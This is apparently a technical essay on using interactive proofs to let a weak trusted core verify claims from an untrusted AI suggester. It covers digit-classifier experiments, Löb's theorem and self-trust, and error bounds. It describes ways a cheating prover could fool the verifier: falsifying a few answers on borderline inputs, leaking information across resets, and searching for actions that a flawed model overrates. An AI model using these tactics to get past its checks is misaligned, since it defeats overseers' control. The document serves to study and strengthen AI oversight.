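Guan and colleagues tested an implementation with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier predicts a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and has the same design as the judge in an early debate experiment by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Each circuit queries the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether most of them yield a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2^8 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

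The implementation reaches an error of 2^-40 in a single run by checking more gates. The verifier needed about 76 oracle queries at every size, with medians between 74 and 80. That is 840,000 times fewer than direct evaluation needs for the largest circuits, but the verifier saved less time than this. It became faster than direct evaluation only at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time. These timings used stored classifier answers, which took a fraction of a nanosecond each to look up. With a slow oracle, the verifier would save time on much smaller circuits. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the larger circuits.

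The second experiment had no oracle and replaced the hash trees of the proof system Flock with resets, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. The prover skipped that hashing and could wait to compute parts of its strings until the verifier asked for them. An error of about 2^-42 was also low enough, because a prover cannot retry in private against a live verifier. Flock aims to make a forger do about 2^128 work, so some of the speed-up comes from the different security target.

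### When a computation is robust enough

The first experiment shows that the protocol works as designed, but not that realistic tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which even the smallest circuit tolerated at least 12.5% wrong answers. The median tolerance was about 31%, meaning that about 81% of the views gave the right digit. Over all images, the classifier was right on only 59.4% of random views. At that rate, an image would tolerate about 9% wrong answers, and the verifier would need nearly 300 queries instead of 76.

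The paper also points out that the verifier doesn't need a prover for such a circuit, because it could sample views itself and take the majority. With 81% of the views correct, about 115 samples are enough for an error probability of 2^-40, by a standard bound. A prover becomes useful when the circuit processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but these circuits did neither.

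A verifier also cannot tell from the protocol whether the computation is robust on a given input, and a prover that chooses the input can look for borderline cases. Suppose the lawyer would approve 490 of 1,000 passages. To claim a majority, the prover needs to falsify only 11 answers. A verifier that assumes ε = 0.1 and checks 20 answers will miss all 11 about 80% of the time.

A simple remedy for a majority vote is to require a margin. If the verifier accepts only records with at least 600 favourable answers, a prover with fewer than 500 real approvals must falsify more than 100 answers. The check then rules out contracts with fewer than 500 approvals, up to the soundness error, without assuming robustness. But an honest prover can no longer prove that a contract with 550 approvals has a majority.

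Chen and colleagues suggest making other tasks robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered human errors but not necessarily against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose all 1,000 passages must pass and five lawyers vote on each. To hide one bad passage, the prover has to falsify at most three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. More lawyers would not help, since the votes on any one passage are always a thousandth of the total. For tasks like this, where a single flaw is fatal, an honest opponent who can point to the flaw remains far more efficient than random checks. Chen and colleagues leave open how to model redundancy formally and which realistic tasks are robust.

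In these models, an honest prover puts every question to the oracle. Asking a lawyer a million questions would save no work, so in practice an AI model would have to predict the answers. The protocols reject after a single mismatch, so a prover that predicts each answer correctly 99% of the time would pass 76 checks with probability of only about 47%. An honest prover could also fail because the lawyer sometimes answers the same question differently. A verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need more questions to distinguish honest mistakes from falsified answers.

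All of these protocols also need a written description of the computation, even if the verifier is too weak to run it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where people cannot describe how to do the task at all.

### Memory that survives the reset

Rewinding requires the further assumption that nothing the prover can read carries information across a reset. Guan and colleagues note that the saved state must include the random numbers the prover will use. They also ignore the resources needed to save and restore the state, although each restore of a large model means copying its state, and their implementation does this before every question.

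The oracle can itself leak information from before a reset. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function whose answer to a question never depends on earlier questions, and a person does not fit this definition. If the prover can consult the lawyer during the protocol, the lawyer may remember a question from before the reset and answer it faster, or mention having seen it already. The web can leak information in the same way if the prover can post to it. The verifier can prevent these leaks by giving the prover a stored copy of the answers instead of live access, as in the digit experiment. For a human judge, this again means either collecting all the answers in advance or relying on the prover to predict them.

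## From an accepted claim to a justified action

An agent can use accepted claims to decide what to do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts, called the suggester, and a fallback policy that gives a default action for every observation. After each observation, the agent proceeds as follows:

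1. The suggester proposes an action, together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least that of the default action.
2. A simple program checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. If it is invalid or missing, the agent takes the default action.

The proofs use a fixed formal system T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If everything that T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, whatever the suggester is trying to achieve. The fallback can be to do nothing, which Fallenstein and Soares consider unlikely to destroy the world. The checking program needs only a definition of expected utility and never has to calculate its value.

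This design came out of research on agents that build their own successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile. If the successor is smarter than its builder, the builder can't predict its actions in detail, because that would require being as smart as the successor, so the builder has to reason about the successor's general properties. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they regard proofs as the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

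### Replacing the formal proof

Suppose the agent's trusted core conducts an interactive proof with the suggester instead of checking a formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares do not consider this case, but a slightly weaker version of their guarantee still holds. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, as in their model, and let the soundness error be ε. If the suggester's claim is true, the agent does at least as well as the fallback whether it accepts or rejects. If the claim is false, the core accepts it with probability at most ε, and accepting it lowers the agent's utility by at most 1. The agent's expected utility is therefore at most ε below that of the fallback for every suggester, provided the suggester names the action before the core tosses its coins.

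The expected loss depends on the stakes. If the worst outcome loses a billion times as much as a typical decision gains, an error probability of 2^-40 adds an expected loss of about 0.1% of a typical gain. With a computationally sound argument, the core must also add the probability that the suggester can break the hardness assumption, which may be far larger than ε.

In exchange, the core can act on claims that have no short written proof. *A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) presents a formal logic in which a formal proof, a run of an interactive proof and a direct observation can all serve as an agent's reason for a belief.

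### Writing the criterion down

The claim "this plan is good" is too vague for a protocol to check. A checkable claim must specify a model of how actions change the world, a criterion such as "the expected payoff is at least c", and a limit on the number of steps.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) gives a toy model of building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is none. The plan "dig, then build" therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 3/8. Building twice without digging succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. The claim "this plan produces a castle within two steps with probability at least 0.4" is true of building twice and false of digging first.

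Claims like this are about how many coin sequences lead to success. Three fair coins can simulate the plan "dig, then build", with one coin for digging and two for building. If there is a moat, building succeeds when the first building coin shows heads. If there is no moat, both building coins must show heads. Three of the eight coin sequences therefore lead to a castle. In a larger model, there may be far too many successful sequences for the core to count, but a prover can certify the number by sum-check. Payoffs between 0 and 1 can be simulated with a few extra coins. For example, a payoff of 5/8 becomes a win in five of the eight outcomes of three more tosses.

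*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) distinguishes evaluating a given plan from deciding whether a good plan exists. How hard such claims are to decide also depends on what the agents can observe and how long they act. The first four rows of the table below come from Littman and colleagues and assume a compactly described model whose state the agent can see. The other two rows come from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013). PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a program's possible sequences of coin flips lead to success. NP^PP adds a search for a plan, and both classes lie within PSPACE.

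| Claim | Class | Provers that can certify it |
|---|---|---|
| This sequence of actions reaches the goal with probability at least θ | PP | One |
| Some sequence of polynomial length does | NP^PP | One |
| Some strategy of any size does, within polynomially many steps | PSPACE | One |
| Some strategy of any size does, with no limit on steps | EXP | Two separated provers, or one bounded prover using an argument |
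| Two agents that cannot share observations have a joint strategy with payoff at least c, within limited time | NEXP | Two separated provers |
| An agent that sees only part of the state has a good enough strategy, with no limit on time | Undecidable | None, unless they share entanglement, and perhaps not even then |

If the core receives a specific sequence of actions, it only has to check that sequence, which is the easiest case in the table. The harder claims matter when the core has to verify that no other plan does better, or when the strategy is too large to write down. Planning within polynomially many steps is in PSPACE for the same reason that single-prover proofs are, with a tree of possible futures in place of the tree of conversations.

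Limiting the time horizon keeps claims checkable by a protocol, and discounting later payoffs can justify the limit. Suppose each step's payoff is at most 1 and is weighted 1% less than the previous step's. All steps after the first 2,000 then contribute less than 0.0000002 in total. The core can count the proposed action's later payoffs as zero and the fallback's as the maximum, and accept the action only if its total is still higher. An agent that cares about an unlimited future without discounting cannot make this approximation.

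No protocol can certify that the model matches the world. For example, the core has to get the assumption that a moat improves a sandcastle's chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2 from outside the protocol. A model can account for some of the ways it might be wrong. Fallenstein and Soares include in theirs an explicit probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, so that the agent's program no longer determines what the agent does, but someone still has to supply that probability.

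### Certifying a rough lower bound

Sum-check gives an exact count but needs a formula that both parties can turn into a polynomial. An older protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser gives only a rough lower bound but requires much less of the verifier. *Lecture 7* (Rubinfeld and Qu, 2020) presents it for a set S of n-bit strings, where the verifier can test whether a string is in S. For example, S might be the set of coin sequences on which a simulated plan ends in disaster. The prover claims that S has at least k members. Let l be the integer such that 2^(l−1) ≤ k < 2^l.

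1. The verifier picks a random hash function h that maps n-bit strings to l-bit strings, and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover looks for a member x of S for which h(x) consists only of zeros, and sends x.
3. The verifier accepts if x belongs to S and h(x) is all zeros.

The hash function only has to come from a pairwise independent family, so it can be easy to invert. Pairwise independence means that the function's values at any two different inputs behave like two independent random strings. One such family computes h(x) = ax + b in a field of 2^n elements, with random a and b, and keeps l bits of the result.

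Let r be the size of S divided by 2^l. Each member of S hashes to zeros with probability 2^-l, so the chance that at least one member does is at most r. If S has fewer than k/4 members, r is below 1/4, and the verifier accepts with probability below 1/4. This bound holds however much computing power the prover has, because no prover can send an x in S that hashes to zeros when none exists.

The chance is also at least r − r²/2, because successes overlap only when two members both hash to zeros, and any given pair does so with probability 2^-2l. This bound is 3/8 at r = 1/2. If S has at least k members, r is at least 1/2, and extra members can only improve the prover's chances, so the chance is at least 3/8. The verifier can therefore tell the two cases apart by repeating the game. With about 3,550 plays and a pass mark of 5/16, the probability of a wrong verdict is below 2^-40.

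The verifier can detect differences smaller than a factor of four by asking for several members of S at once and hashing the whole list. The number of lists of length m is the size of S raised to the power m, so lists of two are enough to detect a factor of two in the size of S.

UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) uses the protocol to prove, without hiding any coins, that two graphs G0 and G1 are not isomorphic. It applies the protocol to a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a relabelled copy H of G0 or G1 and a renaming of vertices that leaves H unchanged, including the renaming that moves no vertex. The four-vertex path has 12 relabelled copies, each with two such renamings, which makes 24 pairs. For graphs with n vertices, there are n! pairs if G0 and G1 are isomorphic and twice as many if they are not, so a lower bound above n! shows that they are not isomorphic.

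For an agent, the protocol is mainly useful for rare events. If a plan fails in 1% of simulated runs, the core can discover this in a few hundred runs. If it fails with probability 2^-50, the core would need about 10^15 runs to see a single failure. A prover acting as a critic could convince the core that the probability of failure is roughly this high. The core has to test only one run each time the protocol is played, so the simulation can be a black box, even one that consults a human judge. The honest critic has the harder task because it must find failing runs with a prescribed hash.

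The protocol is much less useful for showing that a plan is safe, because a safety claim requires an upper bound on the number of failures. A lower bound on the number of successful runs would suffice in principle, but it would have to be extremely precise. For the verifier to distinguish a failure probability of one in a million from two in a million, the prover would have to send lists of nearly 1.4 million runs. Exact counting by sum-check is better suited to such claims, if the model can be written as a formula of manageable size.

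### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", then it also proves S. The system can therefore prove that its own proofs of S are reliable only if it can already prove S.

This prevents Fallenstein and Soares's agent from approving a successor with the same design. To show that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback policy, T would have to prove that any action is good if the successor finds a T-proof that it is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the fallback would be the worst policy.

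The same problem affects trust between agents. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers an agent that knows another agent has proved a statement in the same formal system. The first agent still cannot rely on the statement. Apparently, the best it can do is get the proof, which might be astronomically long, and check it line by line.

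Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

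One partial solution is a ladder of systems in which each proves that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts seven steps up can rewrite itself seven times. Another partial solution is an infinite sequence of systems, each of which can prove that the next is reliable for a limited class of claims, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", for every t. This lets the agent rewrite itself any number of times.

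### Whether a soundness theorem avoids the problem

None of these works considers interactive proofs, so how such proofs bear on self-trust has to be inferred. Sum-check's soundness theorem is about polynomials, not provability, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle to proving it in T. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* contains a machine-checked proof of the theorem and gives reasons to want one. The past errors it lists include a proof system whose stated cheating probability was too low and another that was insecure because its public setup contained extra information. The second error affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

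The value of an action also depends on the agent's future choices, and claims about those choices could bring self-reference back. To avoid this, the agent can require the suggester to show that taking the proposed action now and then following the fallback policy has at least the expected payoff of following the fallback policy from now on. This claim concerns only the model and the fallback policy. If every accepted claim is true, working backwards from the last step shows that the agent does at least as well overall as its fallback policy. With N decisions and a total payoff between 0 and 1, false acceptances lower the expected payoff by at most Nε.

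T can prove this for every possible suggester, if the model treats the core's coins as random. The agent can therefore switch to a far more powerful suggester without predicting its proposals, as long as it keeps the same core and fallback policy. The agent never has to infer that a statement is true because it is provable.

The time limit is essential here too. Suppose the fallback in the button example is to press at once. Waiting one step and then pressing is just as good as pressing now, so without a limit the core would approve waiting at every step, forever. With a limit of 100 steps, the core rejects waiting at the hundredth because no step would be left to press the button.

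The escape depends on which statement the prover certifies. If the suggester uses a short protocol to show that a T-proof of the claim exists, the core does not have to read an astronomically long proof, but it still has to infer that the claim is true from the existence of the proof. T cannot justify that step in general. Limiting proof length is not enough by itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that it holds under weaker assumptions. The suggester should therefore certify the bounded claim about the model directly. For the same reason, the problem returns if the core also accepts arbitrary T-proofs, for example to approve changes to itself.

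Interactive proofs avoid Löb's theorem because T proves only that one particular check is reliable for one class of statements. The check need not be interactive. T can also prove that a checker which multiplies two numbers accepts only correct factorisations, so an agent could trust a successor that used this checker. Interactive proofs extend this kind of trust to many claims that are not known to have short certificates.

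Computational soundness gives only part of this assurance. T can prove that a prover that cheats successfully in Kilian's argument could also find hash collisions, but nobody has proved that the suggester can't find them. The agent must therefore assume without proof that no future suggester can find collisions, even one much stronger than the present one, although Löb's theorem is not the obstacle here.

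Adding such a premise to T as an axiom would be risky. If someone had added the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September 2026, the refutations published in October would have shown that T was inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a core that accepted T-proofs could have approved any action. It is safer to keep the hardness assumption outside T and give it a probability that the agent can revise.

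Reasoning with probabilities may also avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem more generally. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their design. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) similarly finds it plausible that a procedure for making revisable estimates could trust itself. But Fallenstein and Soares warn that an earlier system that replaced proofs with probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

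### Errors over many decisions

If the core checks a million claims with a soundness error of 2^-40 each, and tosses fresh coins every time, the probability that it accepts even one false claim is at most 10^6 · 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 million. This bound holds even if the claims are not independent and the suggester chooses each one after studying all the earlier conversations, because it still cannot predict the coin tosses for the next check.

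A core that checked a million claims per second for a year would need an error probability of about 2^-65 per claim to keep the total risk near one in a million. For a sum over 100 variables with degree 3 in each, sum-check achieves this in a field of about 2^74 elements. The number of claims has to include rejected attempts and, if a hash function supplies the questions, attempts the prover makes privately.

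If the honest prover always passes, as in sum-check, the core can do better by treating the first rejection as evidence of cheating or a fault and following the fallback policy from then on. The suggester's first false claim either passes, with probability at most ε, or is rejected, which ends the suggester's influence. The probability that the core ever accepts a false claim is therefore at most ε, however many claims it checks. However, a single hardware error can shut out an honest suggester until somebody investigates.

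### True statements that miss the point

A suggester can do harm without making a false claim. The sand-castle model has no variable for the castle next door, so a plan that floods that castle can still meet the criterion. More generally, suppose a model badly overrates one action in a million. A suggester that proposed actions at random would rarely pick one of these, but a suggester that searched for them could propose one every time. Reducing ε does not help, because all the suggester's claims about the model are true.

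This objection applies equally to formal proofs. When Fallenstein and Soares's agent accepts a valid proof that an action has high expected utility, the result is only as good as the definition of expected utility. Replacing the formal proof with an interactive one adds the error ε but does not widen the gap between the statement and what the people who wrote it wanted.

In practice, though, a written proof may reveal more than a sum-check transcript. A person who reads the proof might notice that it relies on an odd feature of the model, whereas the transcript is a list of field elements that gives no hint of why the claim is true. The core can recover some of this information by asking for more certified facts, such as the probability that the plan leads to states in which nobody has tested the model. But somebody has to think of those questions in advance, and the answers also come from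 the model.
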